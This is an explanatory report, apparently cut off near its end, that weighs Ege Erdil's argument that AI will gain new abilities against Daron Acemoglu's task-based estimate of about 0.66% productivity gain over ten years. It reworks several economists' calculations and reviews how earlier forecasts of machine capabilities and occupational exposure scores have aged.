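# Whether the next ten years of AI will extend what language models do now or add abilities they lack

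## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text such as answers, reports, translations and computer code. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have made very different estimates of how much these systems will add to economic output.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimates AI's effect on output from the share of tasks it affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. Ege Erdil (2025) reports the result in *What AI can currently do is not the story* as about 0.7% more output after ten years. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) think much faster growth is possible. They call growth "explosive" when world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak within a year, roughly ten times the pace of today's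 richest economies. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output almost fourteenfold.

These forecasts predict different things. Erdil and Besiroglu make their claim conditional on AI that can replace people in most kinds of work. They give about even odds that such automation and the growth after it will happen by the end of the century, and they do not forecast it for the next ten years. Some of the gap therefore comes from the different dates, and some from other disagreements, such as those over regulation or how quickly an economy can add energy and machines. But a good part of it comes from what each side assumes AI will be able to do.

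### Erdil's argument of March 2025

Erdil wrote his essay as a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. He contrasts two ways of forecasting. One starts with what AI does today and extrapolates from how fast it has improved. The other estimates how hard a task is in itself, based on how much computation the human brain uses for it, how much data exists to learn it from, and how difficult it is to tell a machine whether it did well. Economists mostly prefer the first method, and Erdil thinks it misleads them when they forecast a decade ahead.

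1. Estimates of AI's economic effect anchor on the tasks that AI can help with when the economists write, and assume that AI gets cheaper and better at those tasks or spreads slowly to neighbouring ones.
2. Anchors of this kind have failed before. The AI of a decade later did things that the forecasters had not considered.
3. Most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks that current systems cannot do at all, or do very poorly.
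4. Conclusion: the estimates are too low, and over ten years they are much too low.

He concedes that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. He even calls Acemoglu's number reasonable for a hypothetical technology that could be summed up as "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models). But he objects that ten years of progress should bring something else.

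The failure of past anchors is a reason to think that today's list of tasks will also prove incomplete, but it does not yet show that the missing tasks are worth a lot of money. A list can omit many tasks and still give roughly the right total if those tasks account for a small share of wages, or if firms take fifteen years to start using AI for them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about where the gains will come from. For that claim to hold, AI must acquire the missing abilities within the decade, and firms must use them widely enough in that time to raise output noticeably. Erdil spends most of the essay on the abilities and says little about how quickly firms would use them.

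The argument also doesn't require AI to do everything by 2035. Seven weeks later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave only about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work (jobs people can do from home) within ten years. His median estimate was about twenty years. Many AI researchers expect it much sooner, so he is a sceptic by their standards. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They explained this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in the company.

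### Models, training and computing power

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A training program sets the weights automatically. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The program compares the prediction with the real continuation, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

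Developers then train the model further. They may show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training program rewards the better ones. The reward can be based on people's preferences or, where one exists, on an automatic check, such as checking the answer to a sum or testing whether a program runs.

All of this takes computing power, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model. According to Erdil, the largest training runs passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a one followed by twenty-four zeros, around 2023. Researchers discuss numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Running the finished model also takes computing power, and a model that reasons at length before answering uses much more than one that answers straight away.

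### From tasks to output

Economists who study automation break jobs down into tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a US database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For example, an acute care nurse sets up and monitors equipment such as ventilators, and an online merchant e-mails customers to confirm sales. People outside an occupation tend to underestimate how many tasks it involves. In the interview with Patel, Erdil gave the example of travel agents. He thinks they spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, which looks like the whole job, so software that books flights would leave most of their work to them.

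Exposure is the share of work, usually weighted by wages, that a given AI technology could speed up or take over. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. About 15% of US tasks met this test with the model alone. The share of the same tasks rose to between 47% and 56% when they also assumed software that developers could build on top of the model.

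Other researchers use different thresholds for exposure, so figures from different studies are rarely directly comparable. For instance, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) counts a whole job as exposed when generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

To get from exposure to output, economists often use total factor productivity, or TFP: output per combined unit of labour and capital. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard formula for it in one of their models,

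Y = A × L<sup>0.7</sup> × K<sup>0.3</sup>

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (buildings, machines, computers) and A is TFP. If new software lets the same staff with the same machines produce 1% more, A rises by 1% and so does output. Acemoglu's method deals in gains of this kind. It rests on Hulten's theorem, by which, for small changes, the economy-wide productivity gain equals the affected tasks' share of output times the cost saving on them.

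Erdil and Besiroglu instead count AI as part of L, which in their model includes digital workers, AI systems that each do the work of a person. Investors can pay for more digital workers in a way they cannot pay for more people, and if L and K both double, output doubles even if A stays the same. But this only works if the AI can replace a worker, including in the parts of the job that today's systems fail at. An AI that only drafts the worker's e-mails would again produce a modest rise in A.

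Adoption means that firms and people use an ability. It can lag far behind the ability itself. Eloundou and colleagues don't predict when people will use language models for the tasks they count, and they warn that technical feasibility does not guarantee a gain in productivity. Their raters had trouble rating meetings and negotiations, where a model might well help but several people would have to change their habits first. They also had trouble with counselling and with decisions where a rule or custom calls for human judgement. A model could become quite good at such work, yet output might hardly change for years.

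### What "qualitatively new" can mean

People who argue about whether AI will gain "qualitatively new" abilities may have any of three things in mind.

An ability is **new in its results** when a kind of task goes from almost certain failure to success often enough to be useful, however the developers achieved it. This depends on the success rate one requires, which differs from task to task. A tool that drafts letters still saves its user time if one letter in five needs correcting, but a payment system with that error rate is worthless.

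An ability is **new in its training** if developers could not get it by making the existing kind of model bigger, and had to find another way to train it. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu gave the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Besiroglu said that adding text would not have turned AlphaZero into a general intelligence, even though an enthusiast could once have thought text was all it lacked, because developers had to rethink the training. Patel suspected that language models are different and already have the main piece in place, because teaching them to chat, and later to reason, seemed to add only about 1% to the computing used in pre-training. Besiroglu answered that these steps look easy only to someone who can build on years of earlier work. The two could agree on which tasks models have learned to do and still disagree about whether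 those abilities were new in this sense.

An ability is **new in its equipment** if the system needs a kind of input or output that it lacks. Erdil pointed out to Patel that he could not ask Claude, Anthropic's language model, to pick up a cup and move it. Writing better text would not change that. The model would need cameras, an arm, and training that connects camera images to arm movements.

An ability can be new in one of these ways and not in the others, as reasoning models show. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. o1 scored 74% on a hard American school mathematics exam where its predecessor had scored 12%. The older model could already solve some of the problems, but o1 usually solved those that the older model usually got wrong, which is close enough to new in its results. The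 training was partly new as well, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve the chain of steps. The equipment was the same, and OpenAI called o1 "a new large language model".

So better language models and new abilities do not exclude each other. Erdil uses this shift in mathematics as an example of an ability that appears suddenly, so his phrase "LLMs, but better" must mean roughly the same list of tasks, done better, rather than everything that is still a language model. Someone can therefore expect language models to dominate AI until 2035 and still accept Erdil's whole argument. Someone who expects a completely different design to replace them can side with Acemoglu, if the replacement does the same tasks at a lower price.

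The effect on output depends on whether the results are new, because an employer who pays for a finished task saves the same amount however the developers trained the system. Training and equipment matter more for the timing, because nobody can schedule the discovery of a training method and building robots requires factories. In this report, a new ability means doing a kind of task at which current systems always or almost always fail. An extension means doing tasks that current systems already do in part, but better, faster or more cheaply. In Acemoglu's calculation, an extension mostly increases the saving on tasks that are already exposed to AI, whereas a new ability increases the share of tasks that are exposed. Erdil and Besiroglu use the term "unlock" for when AI gains abilities across a broad field at once, such as complex games, fluent language or abstract reasoning.

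Which abilities count as "current" depends on when a forecast starts. Erdil wrote in March 2025, so his ten years end in 2035, while a forecast that starts in October 2026 runs to 2036. If AI learned to do a kind of task in early 2026, that ability counts as new when judging Erdil's argument but as current in the later forecast.

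## How an output estimate is built from today's abilities

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies four numbers: the share of US work that AI could help with, the share of that work where using AI would be profitable, the labour cost that AI would save there, and labour's share of total costs. He took the numbers from other people's research and warns that nobody can know them accurately. Examining each number shows which would have to change for the estimate to be large.

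### The four inputs

Acemoglu takes the share of exposed tasks from Eloundou and colleagues, using their ratings that assume extra software built around language and image models. He leaves out their more speculative ratings of what such software might eventually do, because he doesn't expect those abilities in the near future.

He also needs to estimate how much of each task AI could do. For this he uses ratings by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which scored every task at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. He counts only tasks rated above 50% as exposed, which leaves 4,089 tasks. These make up 20% of the wage bill when weighted by what US employers pay in each occupation. The strict cut-off helps explain why his figure is so far below the 47% to 56% of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues reported when they assumed the extra software.

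Exposure only means that AI could do the work. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether automating it would be worthwhile for a firm. They studied computer vision, which is software that interprets images. In their example, a small bakery employs five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time on checks such as whether the ingredients have gone off. A camera system would save the bakery at most about $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost to build and maintain. The researchers made this comparison for 414 visual tasks across US businesses. They surveyed people who knew the jobs to find out how accurate a system had to be, and estimated the cost of the engineering, data and computing. Automation was worth paying for in tasks that made up 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks.

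Acemoglu reads this 23% as the share of exposed work that firms could profitably automate within ten years. But Svanberg and colleagues describe it as the share worth automating at today's costs if each firm builds its own system. Their calculation accounts for time only by assuming that a system lasts five years and that computing gets 22% cheaper each year. The 23% therefore describes the choice firms faced when the researchers wrote. They discuss falling costs separately, as something that would speed up adoption.

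The percentage also refers only to replacing the worker on a task. Svanberg and colleagues leave out tools that are less capable than the worker but could still help, while Acemoglu applies the percentage to all exposed work, including work where AI would only assist. He admits that extending a result about computer vision to everything else is "not an innocuous step" and says he had no other source.

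For language models, 23% may well be too low. Computer vision is unprofitable for the bakery mainly because of the upfront cost of its own system, whereas a firm that subscribes to a chatbot shares that cost with a huge number of other customers. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper by some of the same researchers, models firms that can automate part of a task instead of all or none of it, which they often prefer because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. If each firm pays for its own system, only about 11% of the wages for visual tasks is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The percentage rises substantially if all firms doing the same task share one system. So the input could be half of what Acemoglu assumes or well above it, depending on who pays to develop the AI.

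Acemoglu bases his estimate of the saving on labour on two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that professionals finished short writing tasks, such as press releases, 40% faster with ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer service staff resolved requests about 14% faster with an AI tool that suggested replies. Acemoglu treats the average, 27%, as the saving in labour costs. He leaves out a third experiment, in which Peng and colleagues found that programmers finished 56% faster with an AI coding assistant. He excludes it because the assistant's training suited the test task, a simple web server, unusually well. Including it would raise his final result from 0.66% to 0.89%.

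Wages are only part of what it costs to do a task. In the industries where exposed work takes place, they make up 53.5% of costs, so a 27% saving on labour becomes a 14.4% saving overall. The whole calculation is then

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

In this estimate, AI cuts costs by 14.4% on tasks worth 4.6% of GDP (the value of everything the economy produces), so the economy produces 0.66% more with the same labour and capital.

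Acemoglu thinks this is still too high, because the experiments covered work that AI learns easily. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between actions and results, as boiling an egg does. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard to learn because many past events could matter and there is no large collection of correct diagnoses and cures. A model therefore has to learn mostly from what doctors do, and it will tend to become about as good as the average doctor.

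A research assistant sorted 500 of the exposed tasks into easy and hard by hand, and an algorithm trained on that sample sorted the rest. About 73% of the exposed work, measured by wages, turned out to be easy. For the hard tasks Acemoglu guesses a labour saving of 7%, half of what the customer service experiment found, which comes to 3.7% of total costs. The estimate becomes

0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053

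or 0.53%. The guess has little influence on the result. If AI saved nothing at all on hard tasks, the total would still be about 0.48%, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, it would be 0.66% again.

These figures are for productivity. The rise in output should be somewhat larger, because firms invest more when their productivity rises. If the capital stock grows in step, Acemoglu estimates that GDP will be 0.93% to 1.16% higher after ten years. If firms invest as much in response to AI as they did in response to earlier automation, he estimates 1.4% to 1.56%. The 0.7% that Erdil quotes as the effect on output is the effect on productivity. Acemoglu's range for output goes up to about twice that.

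### Hulten's theorem and its limit to small changes

Hulten's theorem lets Acemoglu estimate a productivity gain by multiplying the affected tasks' share of GDP by the cost saving on those tasks. If tasks worth 5% of GDP become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.5%. Some workers also move to different tasks, and prices change, but Acemoglu can leave out these effects when the improvement is small. In a competitive economy, workers and machines are already roughly where they produce the most value, so moving a few of them changes total output very little.

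When AI makes some tasks much cheaper, their share of total spending can rise or fall, so the starting share is no longer the right one to multiply by. The result also depends on how the improvement is measured. Suppose AI affects tasks that make up 20% of all costs. If those tasks become 1% cheaper, productivity in them also rises by about 1%, and either measure gives the economy a gain of about 0.2%. If their cost falls to a tenth, the saving is 90% but productivity rises by 900%, so multiplying by 20% gives a gain of either 18% or 180%.

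The true figure depends on how easily the economy can use more of the cheap tasks in place of the others. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, and Acemoglu sets it at 0.5, which means that tasks mostly need each other and substitute poorly. With that value, the cost of producing one unit of output falls to

(0.8 + 0.2 × √0.1)² ≈ 0.745

of its old level, and productivity rises by about 34%. Neither simple multiplication comes close.

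Acemoglu's inputs are small enough for the cost saving to approximate the productivity gain, but the choice between these measures explains most of the gap between his 0.66% and the 0.8% Erdil gets when he rebuilds the estimate. Erdil rounds the labour saving to 30% and labour's share of costs to 50%, which makes exposed tasks 15% cheaper. Multiplying that 15% by 4.6% would give 0.69%. Erdil instead converts the saving into a productivity gain. Something that costs 0.85 of its old price yields 1/0.85 = 1.176 times as much per dollar, a gain of 17.6%, and multiplying that by 4.6% gives 0.81%. The difference has no practical effect on Erdil's argument, but the same conversion greatly changes an estimate that assumes much bigger gains per task.

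### How well "LLMs, but better" describes the estimate

Erdil's label for the technology in Acemoglu's paper is partly too narrow, because the paper covers more than what chatbots could do when Acemoglu wrote it. His exposed tasks include those that AI could do only with software nobody had built yet, and he includes computer vision. He says he means his numbers to apply to all of AI.

But the label also credits Acemoglu with including improvements in AI's performance at a task, which his calculation leaves out. "LLMs as of 2023, with more software around them" would be more accurate. The 27% saving comes from an early version of ChatGPT and a customer service tool of about the same age, and it stays at 27% for the whole decade. The only progress Acemoglu considers is lower costs. If computer vision became 10% cheaper every year, firms could profitably automate 30% of exposed tasks instead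 of 23%, and the gain in productivity would be about 0.9%. He considers even that cost decline "quite aggressive", because cheaper chips don't make programmers or data cheaper.

Acemoglu deliberately leaves out effects that are closer to what Erdil has in mind. He mentions AI's successes in predicting how proteins fold, but omits any effect on science because he thinks large advances are unlikely within ten years. He also omits new kinds of work that AI could make possible. For instance, an electrician could get reliable advice on the spot about a fault in unfamiliar equipment and take on repairs that are now too difficult. Acemoglu believes such work could bring much bigger gains than the ones he counts, but he leaves it out because it is hard to measure and because he thinks the industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data. He agrees with Erdil that the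 larger gains lie outside his estimate, and possibly outside today's kind of model, since achieving them might take a major change in how developers build language models.

Accounting for other omitted factors would lower the number. Acemoglu points out that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and that many of the exposed tasks are in small and medium-sized firms. He also cites research suggesting that firms may need twenty years or more to reorganise around a digital technology before they benefit from it. He calls 0.66% an upper bound because he leaves both problems out of the calculation. That is reasonable for the effects he includes, but 0.66% can't be an upper bound on the effects of AI if the estimate leaves out some of the biggest possible ones.

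Acemoglu writes that only a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizeable difference to the result. He doesn't expect much from the other inputs because savings on a task tend to be moderate. Industrial robots, for example, saved about 30% of labour costs. The share of tasks, however, could rise far above 4.6%. This is more or less Erdil's argument about new abilities, which add tasks to the list. In 2026 Acemoglu holds that very large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all human tasks. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether AI that could produce a large effect will exist within ten years, and less about what it would have to do.

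### Other economists' inputs

Other economists have used the same approach and reached much higher estimates without assuming any such technology. In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula using their own reading of the research and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. That median comes to about 7% over ten years, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66% for the whole decade.

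In the same year Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief made an estimate for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They also combined exposure with measured gains per task, but added a forecast of how many firms would adopt AI and a model of how industries buy from one another. Their estimate was 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, or roughly 2.5% to 6% after ten years.

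These estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, although all of them start from tasks that AI could already help with or soon would. The method therefore does not always give a modest result. For comparison, Acemoglu cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of an extra 1.5% of US productivity growth per year, or about 16% over a decade.

### Better models on the same list of tasks

None of this shows what would happen if the models kept improving at the same tasks, which Merali (2025) tried to measure in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. He gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers work from their own professions, such as correcting an analyst's report or interpreting a statistical test. Some worked without AI, and the others each got one of thirteen language models of different ages and sizes. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable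 work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it 5 or higher out of 7.

Merali found that people with AI earned 81% more per minute, not counting the bonus. He also found that with each year of progress in the models, people needed 8% less time for a task. He then projected both results forward. After five years of such progress, a task would take 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66 of the time it takes with today's AI, so a worker with AI would be

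1.813 / 0.66 ≈ 2.75

times as productive as one without, a gain of 175%. He uses this midpoint as the average for the decade and puts it into Acemoglu's formula:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

The result is about 20% more output after ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's productivity figure. The inputs compare as follows.

| Input | Estimate of 0.66% | Estimate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of work | 20% | 19.9% |
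| Share of that work where AI pays | 23% | 100% |
| Gain on each task | 27% lower labour cost | 175% higher productivity |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.57 |

Merali adds no tasks to the list. He assumes that using AI pays wherever it is possible, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage, and this raises the estimate by a bit more than a factor of four. His larger gain per task raises it by another factor of six and a half. Both changes count as extensions of what language models do now. If he is even roughly right, "LLMs, but better" could have a large effect on the economy, and Erdil conceded too much when he called Acemoglu's number reasonable for such a technology.

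There are good reasons to doubt the 20%, however. One is the measure. Acemoglu's formula calls for a cost saving, and Merali enters a rise in productivity. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive costs 1/2.75, or 36%, as much per task, so the saving is 64%. With that number the formula gives

0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. Because the change is so large, Hulten's theorem no longer gives an exact answer in either form. Allowing for substitution with Acemoglu's elasticity of 0.5 gives a gain of just under 10%. That is still far above 0.66%, but it's half of what Merali reports.

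The 81% also looks too high. Merali compares earnings of $1.24 a minute with AI to $0.69 without it. But $0.69 appears to be the intercept of a regression that adjusts for profession and task, not the average for everyone who worked without AI. The unadjusted averages were $1.47 with AI and $0.98 without it, a gain of about 50%.

Even 50% is hard to reconcile with the time people took. Those without AI needed about 1,600 seconds on average, and those with AI needed only about 100 seconds less, a saving of 6% that could easily be due to chance. Both results can be true because average earnings per minute depend heavily on a few very fast workers. If two people each take 20 minutes for a $15 task, they earn $0.75 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 35, their average time is the same, but their average earnings per minute are $1.71. For an employer who pays by the hour, total time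 is what matters. Entering 6% in the formula and keeping Merali's other inputs gives 0.7%, almost exactly Acemoglu's original estimate. This ignores the improvement in quality, which was one of the clearer findings. AI raised the average grade by about 0.6 points out of 7.

The yearly improvement of 8% is also uncertain. Merali estimated it by relating how long people took to the release date of the model they used, treating people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. The trend therefore partly reflects the difference between having AI and not having it, which the projection already counts in the 81%. In a comparison of AI users alone, which avoids this problem, ten times more training compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

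Merali estimates that more than half of the trend, if it is real, comes from training compute, which grew about sixfold a year in the period he studied. After five more years at that rate, models would be trained with over 8,000 times as much compute as today's. If compute grows more slowly, better algorithms would have to make up the difference for the 8% trend to continue.

Merali also applies one average gain to very different kinds of work. AI helped much more with analysis and writing than with tasks that required several steps in other programs, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and e-mailing it. It raised earnings by $0.83 a minute on the analytical tasks but by only $0.18 on the multi-step tasks, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. The participants had only a chat window with few tools, so the experiment probably understates how much AI could help with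 multi-step tasks if it had better access to software. That is a reason to expect larger gains in future, but the experiment didn't measure them.

The gain also appears to depend on how people use the models. On the analytical tasks, the strongest models scored above 6 out of 7 when they worked alone, while people without AI averaged about 3.5. People who used a model averaged about 4.3, however good the model was. Merali concludes that people improved the drafts of weak models and made those of strong models worse. An employer who kept the same division of labour would gain nothing in quality from a better model. One who let the model do the task alone might gain a lot, but would have to rely on work that no person had corrected.

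The fixed list of tasks also limits how large a gain any projection of this kind can show. With Merali's inputs, labour in exposed tasks makes up 0.199 × 0.57, or about 11%, of all costs. If AI did that work perfectly and at no cost, the direct saving would be 11%. Output could grow by more, because people would use more of what had become cheap, but with an elasticity of 0.5 productivity would rise by at most about 27% before any extra investment, or about 2.4% a year over ten years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but the whole ten-year gain would still be smaller than a single year of the growth that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

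## How earlier lists of what machines can do have aged

A ten-year forecast based on a list of tasks depends on how long the list stays accurate. Erdil gives several examples of lists that went out of date. Some support his argument better than others, and he leaves out people who made the opposite mistake of expecting too much too soon.

### Limits that machines got past

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tried to work out which tasks people would still do as computers improved. They thought a computer could take over a task if someone could write down the rules for it, or if it only required matching a simple pattern in past cases. Levy and Murnane thought approving a mortgage met that test but driving a truck did not, because a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to weigh so many things at once that they could hardly imagine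 anyone finding the rules.

That was a sensible view at the time. In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave desert, and the best of them got stuck after about 7 of the 142 miles. But in 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down a full set of rules for a left turn, but Waymo's engineers managed without one by combining maps and sensors with software that learns from recorded driving.

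When Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote *The Future of Employment* (2013), they knew about Google's test cars and expected computers to take over truck driving. In a passage Erdil quotes, they tied what computers can do to "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules", and they concluded that computers do best where people can specify the problem and measure success. Over the next decade, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, produced systems that do many tasks although nobody understands the computations inside them. As Erdil admits, part of the idea survives, because a clear measure of success makes reinforcement learning easier.

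The quotation makes Frey and Osborne look more cautious than they were. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. For this estimate, they and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand. An algorithm then extended the labels to 702 occupations, based on how much each one requires creativity, social skill and dexterity in awkward spaces.

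Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking of jobs has aged badly, at least for the kind of AI that arrived. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine language models rate how much generative AI could help with the tasks in British jobs. The models' ranking has a correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Many of the jobs that looked safest in 2013 are now among those where AI can help most. This doesn't quite refute Frey and Osborne, because they were forecasting replacement by any computer-controlled machine, including robots, over two decades ending in 2033.

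Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, published his list in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. He suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. His table paired inputs with outputs, such as a photo and whether it contains a face, or an English sentence and its French translation. It reflected supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. Erdil points out that the table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which seemed important by 2025.

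However, Ng's title limited his list to what AI could and couldn't do "right now", and he didn't claim that longer tasks would stay out of reach. His table is therefore not a failed forecast by Ng, but it does show how much someone who used it as a forecast would have missed.

In the book *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described machine learning as an advance in statistics that makes prediction cheap, and they expected firms to use far more of it. Erdil says they assumed that future AI would be like the supervised learners of the mid-2010s, only better, and that generative AI proved them wrong.

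They can fairly reply that pre-training is itself a kind of prediction, and they did write that cheap prediction would turn up in "surprising new places", which surely include writing software. But if prediction covers essays and mathematical proofs as well as loan defaults, the theory rules out very little. Someone who accepted it in 2018 could not have used it to list the tasks AI would do in 2025.

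Erdil's remaining example extrapolates from a rate of progress instead of listing tasks. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5% to 10%. At 10% every twenty years, the whole distance would take two hundred years, so Hanson expected human-level AI to be a century or more away. He had to assume that the pace would stay steady and that experts can judge their distance from a goal nobody has reached. Nobody can check his date yet, but the pace already looks wrong. At that rate, a field would have moved only another 7% of the way since 2012, and few language-processing researchers would accept that figure for their own field.

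### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had good reasons to be optimistic. He and Allen Newell had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic by searching through possible steps, using rules of thumb to shorten the search, and they believed that people think in much the same way. By 1985 programs of this kind could choose the parts for a computer order, but no machine could tidy a room or hold an ordinary conversation. Simon and Newell had also predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did beat the champion, but not until 1997, about forty years after the prediction.

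Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning work, told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Neural networks had just become very good at recognising objects in photographs, and scans are also images. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists. Many use software that looks for particular problems, such as a bleed in the brain. Hinton had mistaken reading scans for most of the job, but radiologists also consult with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. He said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

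Makers of driverless cars were wrong for a different reason, since driving is most of a driver's job. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. All three missed their dates. Test cars could handle ordinary traffic fairly early, but one mistake in thousands of miles is too many when there is no driver to correct it, so companies then spent years on rare situations, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light.

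### What the errors have in common

Most of these forecasters reasoned from the method that was working at the time. Levy and Murnane reasoned from written rules, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb from labelled data. Both groups underestimated machines because engineers later found other methods. Simon reasoned from search and Hinton from image recognition, and they overestimated machines because a method that did well on one kind of problem didn't carry over to everything else people do at work.

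This supports Erdil's claim that today's list of AI abilities will look incomplete by 2035, but it is much less useful for predicting which abilities to add. In 2013 it would have been reasonable to expect machines to replace truck drivers well before they could draft a lawyer's letter or paint a picture, but roughly the reverse happened.

The record is no better on dates. Even if Erdil is right about which abilities will arrive, they will come long after his ten years are over if they are delayed as much as chess was. The best-known of the brain-based forecasts he prefers, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, is not yet evidence for or against the approach.

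These cases are also a poor sample, so they show that such lists can be wrong but not how often they are. People remember these predictions because they failed, and few people collect predictions of limits that turned out to be correct. For example, Frey and Osborne expected cramped and cluttered workplaces to hold machines back, and robots still do almost no plumbing.

### Scoring the same jobs again

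Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly measured how exposed hundreds of occupations are to AI, but they changed their methods almost every time, so the scores are hard to compare. Scoring the same occupations the same way every few years would allow a more systematic test, because exposure should rise as the list of AI abilities grows.

Before ChatGPT, researchers had to connect AI to jobs indirectly. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) rated whether tasks had the properties that suit machine learning. Webb (2020) looked for overlaps between the wording of AI patents and descriptions of tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how Felten, Raj and Seamans built their measure. They surveyed 2,000 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked whether each of ten AI applications could be used for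 each of 52 human abilities. They turned the answers into scores for 774 occupations and rescaled them so that the average would be zero however capable AI became. Repeating the survey could therefore show accountants overtaking architects in the scores, but it couldn't show that AI could do more work overall.

Eloundou and colleagues asked about language models directly and found that the earlier measures, together with wages, explained between 60% and 72% of the variation in their scores. Better-paid occupations were generally more exposed to language models, whereas researchers had found the opposite for machine learning in general. The research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) describes a similar shift in exposure, from low-paid routine jobs in older measures of automation to analytical, administrative and managerial jobs in recent measures of AI.

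Much of this shift comes from the technology that the raters had in mind. Henseke and colleagues' ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the machine learning scores of 2018, but at 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures designed for generative AI. The correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' scores was almost the same whether people or GPT-4 had rated the tasks, so the agreement isn't just a result of using language models to produce both sets of ratings.

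British workers in jobs that the new ranking rates as more exposed were also more likely to report using AI, and accounting for five older measures barely weakened that link. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, the estimated share of workers using AI rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024, while in the least exposed fifth it didn't rise.

#### New raters, old rubric

The estimated level of exposure, however, depends on which model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave newer language models the same tasks and scoring instructions that Eloundou and colleagues had used. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the share of an average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51% across models. One model rated 3% of occupations as high-risk, while another rated 51% that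 way. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. Both models came out in 2025, so progress in AI can't explain that disagreement.

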